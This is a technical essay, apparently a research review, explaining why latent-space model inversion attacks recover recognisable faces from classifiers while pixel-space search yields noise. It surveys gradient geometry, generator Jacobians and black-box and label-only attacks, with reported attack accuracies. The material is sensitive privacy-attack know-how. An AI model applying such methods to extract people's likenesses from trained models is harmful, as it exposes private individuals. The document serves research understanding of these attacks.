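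The Gaussian example above shows a similar tension. The best classifier's gradient pointed almost entirely along a faint, low-variance pattern, which is part of the signal because it carries information about the class. But if a generator failed to reproduce that pattern, the tangent space would omit it, and the best possible classifier would get a low alignment score.

The paper also argues that robust training should favour alignment, even when it penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. A penalty on the gradient's squared length splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part makes the training images harder to tell apart, whereas reducing the off-manifold part has no such effect if the data don't vary in those directions. Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this argument. As the penalty grew, ResNet-18 classifiers first became less sensitive to off-manifold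 noise, while their on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. With a much stronger penalty, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* suggests that this may be why robust classifiers are easier to invert.

If the off-manifold gradient were only leftover noise, removing it should not lower accuracy. In the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary test photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%. This drop favours the signal explanation, although robust training could have caused some of it by also suppressing on-manifold features.

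### What the architecture adds

A network's layers can add fine patterns to a gradient regardless of what the network has learned. Many networks shrink the image with strided convolutions, which apply a small filter at every second position. In one dimension, a filter three pixels wide with a stride of two covers every other pixel twice and the pixels in between once. If the filter weights and the gradient arriving from the next layer all equal 1, the input gradient alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, the values are 1, 2 and 4 and form a checkerboard pattern, which trained filters can weaken or strengthen.

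Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, so backpropagation sends the gradient to that position alone and gives the others zero. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly over each block, which leaves visible squares.

A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is exactly linear within each small region of pixel space, so its gradient is constant there. When the image crosses into another region, a neuron switches on or off and the gradient jumps. In a deep network, many such switches can make the gradients at two nearly identical images very different, which is called shattered gradients. Averaging the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of an image smooths out some of the jumps and usually gives a cleaner picture.

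Architecture alone doesn't explain the low alignment. In the robust training experiments, the gradients of ResNet-18 classifiers became aligned when only the training changed. Shah and colleagues also found that the gradients of a fully connected network, with no strides or pooling, highlighted the uninformative block in their two-block images, as a ResNet-18's did. The architecture affects the texture of the static, but training largely determines how much of the gradient is static.

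### From flat subspaces to deep networks

The theorem of Melamed and colleagues depends on perpendicular weights that never change during training, which requires data with no variation outside a flat subspace. Real images only come close to meeting this requirement. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance, but the remaining 5% still changes the weights. Convolutional networks are further from the theorem's assumptions. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and small patches of photographs vary to some extent in all 27 directions, so training changes every part of the filter at least slightly.

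Weight decay should also have removed much of the leftover perpendicular gradient. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, cutting it to 1/√d on CIFAR-10 images would take about 87,000 steps of plain gradient descent, or roughly a tenth of that with the usual momentum. Shah and colleagues started with these values and trained for up to 500 passes through the data, but the gradients of some ordinary classifiers still failed their test. Some of the leftover may have remained because they reduced the step size over time and stopped once the loss was very small.

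In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) consider directions in which training changes the weights slowly, rather than not at all. The loss curves less in directions where the data vary less, but gradient descent has to keep its steps short enough for the direction where the loss curves most. If one direction has a thousandth of the variance of another, learning it can take about a thousand times as many steps.

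Haldar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but the largest insects overlap with the smallest birds, and only a beak distinguishes these. The classifier learns to use wing length quickly and the beak slowly. Until it has fully learned to use the beak, its decision boundary lies close to the data. They proved this for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In experiments, classifiers became more robust with much longer training or with second-order methods, which rescale the steps to suit each direction. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, hindered these gains. Greater robustness of this kind doesn't necessarily improve alignment, because the fully trained classifier has to use the beak, which they define as off-manifold.

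Even in directions that training does affect, the starting weights can matter for a long time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU neurons with a single input and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent approaches it, but the boundary's distance from 0 eventually shrinks only like c/ln(t), where t is the number of steps and c is a constant set by the starting weights. Halving the distance left after 1,000 steps therefore takes until about step 1,000,000. Because the network has only one input, there is no off-manifold direction, so the result is not evidence about alignment.

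Curved manifolds remain an open problem, which Melamed and colleagues pose at the end of their paper. On a curved surface, a direction perpendicular to the data at one image can be tangent to it at another. Training then changes the weights in that direction to fit the other images, which produces an off-manifold gradient at the first. The leakage between two-block images is an example. Shah and colleagues proved that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of that dataset. The leaked part of the gradient contains real information about the classes rather than leftover noise, but that information isn't about the image itself.

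The theorems don't cover modern deep networks, but experiments suggest that these networks respond confidently to changes in almost every direction. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran pixel searches from many random noise images, stopping each one when the classifier's confidence passed 90%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while the photographs in each class varied in about 10 by the same measure. The starting noise accounts for some of this, because it already varies in every direction and each search stopped as soon as it succeeded, but the classifier still accepted images that varied in nearly every direction.

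Salvatore and colleagues got a similar result with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions rather than sort images into fixed classes. Searches for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters each gave images that varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions. This result fits the noise explanation better because no real pattern in photographs corresponds to the meaningless string, although CLIP does convert such strings into points in the same space as real captions.

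## What the generator's Jacobian does to the gradient

Most of the input gradient points off the image manifold. Latent search uses this gradient only to change the latent code and never adds it directly to the image.

### From the pixel gradient to a change in the image

Let g be the pixel gradient ∇_x L at the image G(z), leaving out the penalty on implausible codes. When entry j of the code increases slightly, column j of the Jacobian J gives the rate at which each pixel value changes, and g gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that entry of the code. Doing this for all k entries gives the latent gradient:

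∇_z L = Jᵀg

In the toy face generator with two dials, the first entry of Jᵀg is the dot product of g with the first column of J, which lists how much each pixel changes as the head turns. The entry is large if g is mostly positive at pixels that brighten with the turn and mostly negative at pixels that darken. Noise in g contributes little because the column varies smoothly across the image, so the positive and negative products mostly cancel.

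The off-manifold part n of the gradient g is perpendicular to every column of J, so Jᵀn = 0 and the latent gradient Jᵀg depends only on the tangent part t. For the face classifiers that Peng and colleagues measured, n makes up about 99% of the gradient's squared length. The removal of n is the firmest part of their explanation of why latent search works.

A step of gradient descent changes the code by −ηJᵀg. If the step is small, the image changes by J times that amount:

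G(z − ηJᵀg) − G(z) ≈ −ηJJᵀg

Multiplying J by any vector gives a weighted sum of J's columns, so this change lies in the tangent space. To first order, the loss changes by the inner product of g with the change in the image:

gᵀ(−ηJJᵀg) = −η‖Jᵀg‖²

A small enough gradient step in latent space lowers the loss unless Jᵀg is zero, which happens when g is perpendicular to the tangent space. Latent search then stops, although pixel search could still lower the loss.

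### Why a latent step is not an orthogonal projection

Peng and colleagues describe JJᵀg as the projection of the gradient onto the tangent space. They add that JJᵀ is an orthogonal projection only if J's columns are perpendicular unit vectors, which is far from true of real generators.

The orthogonal projection of g is the vector in the tangent space closest to g. Every vector in the tangent space has the form Jc for some list of weights c. Minimising ‖g − Jc‖² over c gives the equation JᵀJc = Jᵀg, which has a single solution if J has full column rank. The projection is then

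Pg = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg

The latent step lacks the factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹, which corrects for the lengths of J's columns and the angles between them. In *A Geometric Understanding of Natural Gradient*, Bai, Rosenberg and Xu (2022) derive the same formula for a network's weights instead of a latent code, with the functions the network can compute forming the surface. They write that leaving out the inverse "certainly introduces error".

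The singular value decomposition used for the alignment score shows what the error is. It pairs each column u_i of the matrix U with a direction in latent space that moves the image along u_i. The latent directions are also perpendicular to each other, and the singular value σ_i is the distance the image moves per unit of movement in the code. In these terms,

Pg = Σ_i (u_i · g) u_i

JJᵀg = Σ_i σ_i² (u_i · g) u_i

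The latent step thus weights each direction by its squared singular value, σ_i². One factor of σ_i comes from backpropagating the gradient to the latent code, and the other from the generator mapping the change in the code to a change in the image.

Suppose that pixel space has three dimensions and J has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), so the third axis is off the manifold. Let g = (0.1, 0.3, 3), which has an alignment score of about 0.10. The latent gradient is (0.1, 0.03), so a small descent step in latent space moves the image along −(0.1, 0.003, 0). A descent step that uses the orthogonal projection of g moves it along −(0.1, 0.3, 0). Both steps drop the large third entry of g, but the latent step is almost entirely along the first axis, while the projected step is mostly along the second. The two directions are about 70 degrees apart, so for image changes of equal length, the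 latent step lowers the loss only about a third as fast.

Now suppose we make the generator ten times as sensitive to the second entry of the code, so that the entry's Jacobian column becomes (0, 1, 0). The generator can still produce the same images, but the latent step now equals the projection. The direction of the step therefore depends on how the code is scaled as well as on the surface of possible images.

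The direction of steepest descent depends on how we measure distance, but the derivative does not. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats the derivative as a linear rule that gives the loss's rate of change in any direction, and turning this rule into a gradient vector requires an inner product. Latent gradient descent measures distance in the code, so it favours directions that change the image a lot per unit of code, whereas the orthogonal projection measures distance in pixels.

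Pixel distance is also a debatable choice. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) points out that a slightly rotated digit can be far from the original in pixel distance, although it is nearly the same image. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) likewise warns that a geometry derived from pixel distances inherits their limitations. So a latent step isn't a worse search direction just because it isn't an orthogonal projection.

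In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) looked for changes to a record that would alter a classifier's answer about it. They restored the missing inverse by multiplying the latent gradient by the inverse of a matrix that combines JᵀJ with a measure of the decoder's uncertainty, so the path through the data no longer depends on how the code is scaled. On census records, plain latent descent ended at an average distance of 0.41 from the nearest training record after 150 steps, compared with 0.05 for the corrected version. The classifier's average confidence in the desired answer was 0.94 with plain descent and 0.89 with the correction.

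Plain descent reached codes unlike those the decoder was trained on. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inverse, because the uncertainty term discourages movement into regions with little data and the corrected search also changed the records less overall.

### How uneven real generators are

The eigenvalues Wang and Ponce measured are squared singular values, so the weights σ_i² in a latent step cover the same five to ten orders of magnitude. Wang and Ponce also counted the directions needed to account for nearly all of the eigenvalues' sum.

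| Generator | Length of code | Directions for 99% of the sum | Directions for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 53 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 167 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, code z | 512 | 7 | 17 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, code w | 512 | 153 | 345 |
| FC6GAN | 4,096 | 297 | 502 |

StyleGAN2 appears twice because a search can adjust either of its two codes. A small network turns the random code z into a second code w, also with 512 entries, and the rest of the generator makes the image from w.

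To first order, the loss falls by η Σ_i σ_i² (u_i · g)². If the gradient had equal components along all 512 tangent directions, seven of them would account for 99% of this fall in a search over z, compared with 153 in a search over w. The image's movement would be even more concentrated, because its squared length depends on σ_i⁴. A real gradient's components aren't equal, and a large component can make up for a small weight. But a direction whose singular value is a thousandth of another's needs a gradient component a million times as large to move the image equally far.

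These eigenvalues are based on perceptual distance, whereas JJᵀ depends on pixel distance, but the choice made little difference. Wang and Ponce recomputed the eigenvalues with squared pixel error at 100 random codes in each of three generators, and their average correlations with the perceptual eigenvalues were between 0.987 and 0.995. The two sets also fell off at nearly the same rate on a logarithmic scale.

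This unevenness is easy to miss when the code is moved in random directions. A random direction mixes all the singular directions, so the squared speed at which the image changes is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. Wang and Ponce show that the variance of this average is only 2/(k + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues, a factor of 1/129 for BigGAN. StyleGAN2's training includes a penalty meant to make the image change at an even rate, but the penalty uses random directions, so Wang and Ponce expect it to have a limited effect. Gradient descent is much more sensitive to the unevenness because it weights each singular direction separately.

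The directions that change the image fastest are also similar across the latent space. Wang and Ponce took the singular directions at one code and measured how fast they changed the image at another. On a logarithmic scale, these rates correlated with the second code's own eigenvalues at an average of 0.93 for BigGAN, between 0.64 and 0.73 for the z codes of StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, and between 0.87 and 0.89 for their w codes. A search therefore favours roughly the same kinds of change throughout, whoever the target is. For faces, the strongest directions include head orientation, which doesn't identify anybody, as well as age and sex, which narrow the possibilities. The weighting could help or hinder the search for a particular person.

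Much of the unevenness develops during training. In a trained BigGAN, successive layers amplify the same directions. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights, the layers no longer did this, and the eigenvalues became more even. *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018) had already found that the spread of the squared singular values was closely related to two standard measures of image quality, and that limiting the spread during training improved the average scores on both. If a generator's singular values were all equal, JJᵀ would be a multiple of the orthogonal projection P, so the latent step would point in the same direction as Pg.

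Some latent directions have almost no effect. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) found that, in the stage of StyleGAN2 that turns z into w, the smallest singular value was about a billionth of the largest. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits, so a computer can't reliably tell such a direction from one that has no effect. J may then have full column rank mathematically but not numerically, and computing (JᵀJ)⁻¹ would greatly magnify rounding errors.

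An alignment score counts all tangent directions equally, including those along which latent search can hardly move the image, so two classifiers with the same score can differ greatly in how much their gradients help latent search. In the three-dimensional example, swapping the first two entries of g gives (0.3, 0.1, 3) and leaves the score at 0.10, but makes the first-order fall in the loss more than eight times as large. For plain gradient descent, the length of Jᵀg relative to that of g would measure this help more directly, though the ratio depends on how the code is scaled.

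### What Adam and finite steps change

Many searches use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam gives each entry of the code its own step size. It keeps running averages of each entry's gradient and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. If each entry of the code controls one singular direction, the size of its gradient is proportional to σ_i, so dividing by its usual size removes one of the two factors of σ_i. The other remains because the generator still scales each entry's change by σ_i when it turns the code into an image.

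On its first step, Adam changes every entry of the latent code by the same amount and uses only the signs of the gradient. In the example above, the image then moves along (1, 0.1, 0) instead of (0.1, 0.003, 0). That direction is still about 66 degrees from the orthogonal projection.

Adam's correction also depends on which axes the code uses. Rotating the example's latent space by 45 degrees changes neither JJᵀ nor the path of plain gradient descent. But each entry of the code now controls a mixture of the two singular directions, and Adam's first step moves the image only along the first axis.

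Wang and Ponce rotated the latent spaces of several generators so that the axes matched the average singular directions, then used Adam to find codes that reproduced given images. The rotation consistently gave closer matches. Their loss compared two images and didn't involve a target classifier, so we don't know how much the rotation would help model inversion, if at all.

The formulas so far apply to very small steps. With a longer step, the image follows the curved surface and leaves the tangent space at its starting point. If B is a bound on the generator's second derivatives, changing the code by δ moves the image by Jδ plus a remainder of length at most ½B‖δ‖². *PMosFM* (2026), a paper on generators that obey physical constraints, uses this standard estimate to bound the error in the squared distance that the Jacobian predicts. The bound is a term proportional to ‖δ‖³ plus a smaller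 one proportional to ‖δ‖⁴. However large this error is, the image after the step is still an output of the generator.

The off-manifold part of the gradient can still affect the search through the remainder. Suppose the surface is a circle, G(z) = (cos z, sin z), and the loss is −3x₁ + 0.3x₂. At z = 0, the image is (1, 0) and the tangent line is vertical, so the off-manifold part of the gradient is −3 and the latent gradient is 0.3. A step with η = 1 changes z to −0.3. The first-order formula predicts that the loss falls by 0.09, but it rises by about 0.045 because the circle curves left, away from the tangent line, and moving left raises the loss steeply. With η = 0.1, the predicted fall is 0.009 and the actual fall is about 0.008.

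The interaction between n and the curvature can change the loss by at most ½B‖n‖η²‖Jᵀg‖², while the predicted fall is η‖Jᵀg‖². The interaction is therefore sure to be minor only if η is much smaller than 2/(B‖n‖), so a longer off-manifold part can require shorter steps. The interaction reflects how the loss really changes along the surface, so it isn't necessarily a defect. But the generator removes the off-manifold part completely only in the limit of very small steps.

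### Two effects described as denoising

Peng and colleagues conclude that latent search "denoises" the gradient by filtering out its off-manifold part. The word covers two effects that need separate evidence: every candidate image is an output of the generator, and each step goes in a different direction from the one pixel search would take.

The first effect doesn't depend on the gradient. If we replaced g with random numbers at every step, the code would move randomly, but a face generator would still produce faces as long as the code stayed within the range used in training. This is also why latent searches that never compute a gradient end with realistic images. A realistic result is therefore not evidence that the gradient was informative, or that the generator made it more informative.

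The second effect concerns which of the generator's images the search reaches. To reach an image of the chosen person, the tangent part of the gradient has to contain information about that person, and the weighting by σ_i² must leave this information strong enough to guide the search. Removing n doesn't add any such information. This effect is also hard to isolate. A pixel search could move the image along Pg, but because the surface is curved, the image would soon leave it and reach points where no tangent space is defined.

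Cocola's *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) analyses denoising, which means recovering a signal from measurements that contain errors. The signal is an unknown image produced by a known generator with random weights, and each of the m measurements is a random weighted sum of the image's pixel values plus a small error. Cocola proves that if the generator's layers are wide enough and there are enough measurements, gradient descent on the code recovers the image with an error of order √(k/m) times the length of the measurement noise. With k = 100 and m = 12,288, the factor is about 0.09, ignoring constants. This is the same as the chance alignment score for those dimensions, since a k-dimensional surface can fit only a small part of random noise.

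Model inversion has no counterpart to the measurement errors, because g and Jᵀg are both exact derivatives, apart from rounding. Computing g again at the same image gives the same static. Even if the static is left over from the classifier's random starting weights, those weights are now a fixed part of the classifier, and changing the image along the static lowers the loss. Latent search therefore leaves out image changes that would lower the loss but that the generator can't make, rather than correcting an error in g.

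Latent search may ignore information about the class. Cocola's theorem assumes that the signal lies on the generator's surface, so anything off the surface is noise. But a classifier may also rely on non-robust features that the generator can't reproduce, and latent search ignores these along with everything else in n.

### When the generator can produce almost any image

The two effects are easiest to tell apart in a generator that can produce any image, such as a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network whose code has as many entries as the image has pixel values, so k = d. It is trained to turn random codes from a standard Gaussian into images like those in its training set. Because it is invertible, every image, even pure static, has exactly one code. The tangent space is therefore all of pixel space, so the orthogonal projection leaves every gradient unchanged and the alignment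 score is always 1.

Latent search can still behave very differently from pixel search. Suppose each image has two pixel values and the data lie within about 0.01 of the first axis. A flow that fits them might be G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂), with singular values of 1 and 0.01. If the pixel gradient g is (0.1, 3), a pixel step moves the image 30 times as far away from the axis as along it. A latent step changes the image in proportion to (0.1, 0.0003), which is 0.003 times as far away from the axis as along it.

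Multiplying the gradient by a matrix in this way is called preconditioning. It speeds up movement in some directions and slows it in others, without making any image unreachable. With η = 1 and a constant gradient, moving the image 3 units away from the axis takes one pixel step but 10,000 latent steps. By then z₂ is 300, which is extremely improbable under a standard Gaussian, so even a mild penalty on implausible codes would keep the search from getting that far.

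| | Generator with k much smaller than d | Invertible generator with k = d |
|---|---|---|
| Images the search can reach | a k-dimensional surface | every image |
| Part of the gradient with no first-order effect | everything perpendicular to the surface | none |
| Weight on the other directions | σ_i² | σ_i² |
| Orthogonal projection | removes the perpendicular part | leaves the gradient unchanged |

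If the generator is invertible, every local minimum of the loss in pixel space is also a local minimum in latent space. Images of static that minimise the loss are therefore still minima, and moving to latent space changes only the path of the search. The result can depend heavily on where the search starts and when it stops.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that searching a well-trained flow's latent space shrinks the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data, and they demonstrate the effect on photographs of faces. Starting from a person without blond hair, pixel search raised a classifier's confidence in "blond" to about 99% by adding what looked like noise, while latent search reached the same confidence by visibly changing the hair. Preconditioning alone can therefore make the difference between noise and a meaningful change. But these searches started from a real photograph and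 stopped once the classifier was confident enough, so they don't show that preconditioning could turn a random starting point into a particular person's face.

Dombrowski and colleagues also state that a well-trained flow maps almost entirely to the data manifold. Since the flow can produce static, this can only hold for codes of ordinary size.

Most generators used for model inversion both restrict the search and precondition it. FC6GAN, with its 4,096-entry code, restricts the search less than most. Wang and Ponce describe it as good at fitting arbitrary patterns but not especially photorealistic, yet 297 directions account for 99% of its eigenvalue sum. When they used a gradient-free search to find images that strongly activate particular AlexNet units, limiting the search to 500 of the 4,096 directions didn't lower the activations it reached.

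In practice, very uneven preconditioning can have much the same effect as restriction. If a direction's weight is a ten-billionth of the largest, a search of 50 or even 1,500 steps will barely move along it, even though the generator can produce images that differ in that direction. The number of steps therefore partly determines which images the search can reach. The same would be true of searching the weights of an untrained network that can produce almost any image, including static, but takes many steps to produce static.

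## Experiments that compare pixel search with latent search

Zhang and colleagues ran pixel search and latent search on the same classifiers. Their main targets were three face classifiers (VGG16, ResNet-152 and face.evoLVe) trained on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of 1,000 people from the CelebA collection. For pixel search, they used the 2015 method of Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart. They also tested a prior-only baseline, a network that produced realistic faces from public photographs without using the target model.

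They scored the results with an evaluation model, a separate classifier that recognises the same people with 96% accuracy. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that this model assigns to the intended person. The figures in brackets are the share for which the intended person is among the model's top five predictions.

| Target model | Pixel search | Prior only | Latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
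| VGG16 | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 28% (53%) |
| ResNet-152 | 0% (1%) | 0% (0%) | 44% (72%) |
| face.evoLVe | 0% (1%) | 0% (0%) | 46% (76%) |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of about 75%, which is the difference between 76% and 1% in the last row. The target models assigned the pixel-search images to the intended people, so the search achieved its objective.

Pixel search may still have recovered some information about the target person. For face.evoLVe, the pixel-search images were an average distance of 2,249 from the centre of the person's photographs in the evaluation model's feature space, compared with 2,425 for the prior-only faces and 1,803 for latent search. This would be consistent with separately trained networks sharing some patterns that people can't see, though distances are hard to interpret when measured on images that look like static.

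The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, where attack accuracy was 40% for pixel search and 80% for latent search. The target model classified the digits 5 to 9, so guessing would give 20%. The generator was trained only on images of the digits 0 to 4 and blends of them. On chest X-rays from seven disease classes, pixel search reached 14%, the same as guessing, and latent search reached 71%.

### What the prior-only baseline rules out

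The prior-only baseline produced realistic faces but scored 0%, so latent search must have got its information about each person from the target model. This rules out the possibility that latent search scored well in the table only because the evaluation model rewards any realistic face, or because the public photographs happen to include good likenesses of the private people.

The prior-only baseline matters more when the search starts with part of a photograph of the target. In another test, Zhang and colleagues supplied a photograph of the target person with the centre of the face blocked out. Against face.evoLVe, pixel search scored 12%, the prior-only baseline 34% and latent search 82%. The visible part of the photograph and a plausible guess at the rest were therefore enough to reach about 40% of latent search's score.

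The baseline doesn't show that latent search needs a gradient, because it may be enough to use the classifier to pick the best match from many random faces. The comparison with pixel search doesn't show it either, because moving to latent space changes both the images the search can reach and the direction of each step.

*Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (Basu, Izmailov and Mesterharm, 2019) describes a smaller experiment with the same limitation. Basu and colleagues ran both searches on small classifiers of digits and clothing, and judged the results by eye. Pixel search gave unrecognisable images that the classifiers labelled confidently, even when it used the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. Latent search gave recognisable digits and clothes, but the generators' training images included the target classes, so the search only had to choose among kinds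 of image that the generators already produced.

### An earlier test on single neurons

Latent search first appeared in research on what individual neurons respond to. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) adjusted a generator's latent code to maximise the activation of one unit in a network. When the unit is a class's logit, this is the same task as model inversion, but without the aim of exposing private data.

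Their generator rebuilds a photograph from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. FC6GAN, the generator with 4,096 code entries that Wang and Ponce measured, works the same way. When they searched their generator's code for images that activate CaffeNet's output units, they got detailed images of whole objects, such as table lamps and birds. Keeping each code entry within the range typical of real photographs improved the images substantially.

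Nguyen and colleagues also compared generators while keeping the classifier fixed. Generators that work from earlier, convolutional layers reconstruct photographs more accurately, but searching their codes produced repeated fragments instead of whole objects. So the search can fail even when the generator is able to produce the right image. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each entry of an early layer's code controls only a small patch, so the search has to make the patches fit together while adjusting each one separately. These codes also have many more entries, which may make them harder to search.

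They then asked whether the images reflected the unit or the generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled for the first network, their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator throughout, the units for altered classes produced cut-up objects in the first network, wrong colours in the second and washed-out detail in the third, while the units for ordinary classes often produced normal-looking objects. The generator had learned from ordinary photographs, so these alterations must have come from the classifiers. As with Basu and colleagues, the evidence is visual, without accuracy figures.

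The generator produced its best images for CaffeNet, whose features it had learned to invert, and worse ones for GoogLeNet and ResNet. The difference in architecture could explain this, or the gradient could degrade as it passes through a deeper network.

### One generator for many classifiers

Early inversion methods tailored the generator to the target model. Zhang and colleagues trained their generator using the target's internal features, and Chen, Jia and Qi (2020) also used the target's predictions on public images. In *Plug & Play Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) instead used a public StyleGAN2, which generates 1,024 by 1,024 pixel faces, against many classifiers without changing it. They dropped the discriminator penalty, gave the classifier randomly cropped versions of each image, and kept the images whose scores stayed highest under further cropping.

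Attack accuracy was 93–95% on three FaceScrub classifiers and 73–83% on three CelebA classifiers. With a generator trained on faces in works of art, accuracy fell to 73–80% on FaceScrub and 31–40% on CelebA. The range of faces a generator can make therefore strongly affects accuracy, even when the classifier and search method stay the same.

Struppek and colleagues also compared their method with older ones on one FaceScrub classifier, with all the generators trained on FFHQ. Zhang and colleagues' method reached 13.1%, Chen and colleagues' reached 5.7%, and Struppek and colleagues' reached 88.5%. All three methods remove the off-manifold part of the input gradient, so removing it doesn't by itself guarantee a good result.

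One of their changes was to the loss. With cross-entropy's shrinking gradient, the search may keep features of its random starting face that the target person doesn't have. Struppek and colleagues replaced it with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance. They divide the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a vector u, and compare it with a vector v that has 0.9999 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere:

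L = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Suppose a classifier has 530 classes, the chosen logit is 20, and each of the others is 1 or −1 in about equal numbers. The softmax probability of the chosen class is then about 0.999998, so the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the chosen logit is about −0.0000017. But the chosen class's entry in u is 20/549, or about 0.036, which is far from 0.9999. The Poincaré loss is still about 9.8, and its derivative is about −0.0035, roughly 2,000 times as large as cross-entropy's, so the search can keep changing the face long after the classifier assigns it to the chosen class.

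In a test against one FaceScrub classifier, switching back to cross-entropy loss lowered attack accuracy from 93.95% to 76.02%. Both runs used the same generator and classifier, so how the attack uses the gradient clearly affects the result. The gradient's size may not be the only reason, because the two losses also weight the other classes' logits differently, which changes the gradient's direction.

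### Latent searches that never see a pixel gradient

If latent search worked only by filtering the pixel gradient, it should fail without one. Black-box methods test this because they use only the model's outputs.

*MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with the random codes whose images the classifier scores highest, mixes the entries of high-scoring pairs, changes some entries at random, and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent, a network that takes one code and outputs another. The agent's reward is higher when the classifier gives the new code's image high confidence for the chosen person and low confidence for everybody else.

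*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used only the classifier's predicted label. The search draws random codes until the classifier labels one of the generated images as the chosen person. It then tries 32 codes on a sphere around that code and moves away from those whose images get a different label. When all 32 get the right label, it enlarges the sphere by 30% and continues, so the code moves towards the middle of the region that the classifier assigns to that person.

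Han and colleagues tested all these methods on CelebA classifiers at 64 by 64 pixels. Every search in the table used the same generator except Chen and colleagues' method, which needs its own.

| Search | Uses from the classifier | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | gradients | 18.5% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | gradients, and predictions for training the generator | 70.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
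| An and colleagues, genetic version | confidences | 41.3% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Han and colleagues | confidences | 65.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| Kahla and colleagues | labels | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |

With the same generator, all three gradient-free searches beat Zhang and colleagues' gradient search by a wide margin. The reinforcement learning search also beat the stronger gradient search on two of the three classifiers. Attack accuracy is an imperfect measure of likeness, but its weaknesses apply to every row.

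*Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searches for a distribution of latent codes instead of a single code, and reports results comparable to the best black-box attacks. *PPO-MI* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to search the latent space of a pretrained generator. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) labels public images with the target model's predictions, then uses them to train a diffusion model (which turns noise into images in stages) to generate images for a given label. To recover images of a class, it gives the diffusion model that class's label, so this stage needs no search.

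### What their success implies

Gupta, Adami and Dolson made random pixel changes instead of following a gradient and still got static, while latent search without gradients produces faces. Across these experiments, whether the picture is recognisable correlates with whether the search adjusts pixels or a latent code, and not with whether it uses a gradient. The classifiers and stopping rules differed, but this pattern is hard to explain if the main obstacle is noise in the pixel gradient. Much of the improvement comes from restricting the candidates to a generator's images, so filtering the gradient can't be the whole explanation.

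A latent search has to stay among the generator's good images, as well as on the surface of images it can produce. A gradient search by An and colleagues supports this. They searched StyleGAN's z codes for one person from six starting faces, with and without a limit on the size of the code's entries. Without the limit, the codes drifted far from those used in training and the faces became scrambled. The off-manifold part of the gradient can't have caused this directly, because every step passed through the generator's Jacobian, which removes that part. Even with the limit, some of the final images were unrecognisable.

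A supporter of the geometric account could argue that these searches obtain the tangent part of the gradient by another route, which is a fair description of the label-only method. Kahla and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the average direction this method estimates approaches the true gradient as the sphere grows. The method estimates the direction in latent space, where the corresponding gradient is Jᵀg. So the classifier's responses to changes along the surface do carry information about the person, as the geometric account requires. But these methods query the classifier only on generated images, so they have no off-manifold part to remove. The "denoising" comes from restricting the candidates, not from a separate mechanism.

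Restricting the search to latent codes also makes it practical to search without gradients. We can estimate the gradient by measuring how the classifier's confidence changes along N random directions in a k-dimensional space, then averaging the directions, each weighted by its change. The cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(N/(N + k)). With N = 32 and k = 100, it is about 0.49. In a pixel space of 12,288 dimensions, the same 32 queries give about 0.05, and reaching 0.49 would take nearly 4,000 queries per step. Estimates from labels alone are rougher, because labels carry less information than confidences.

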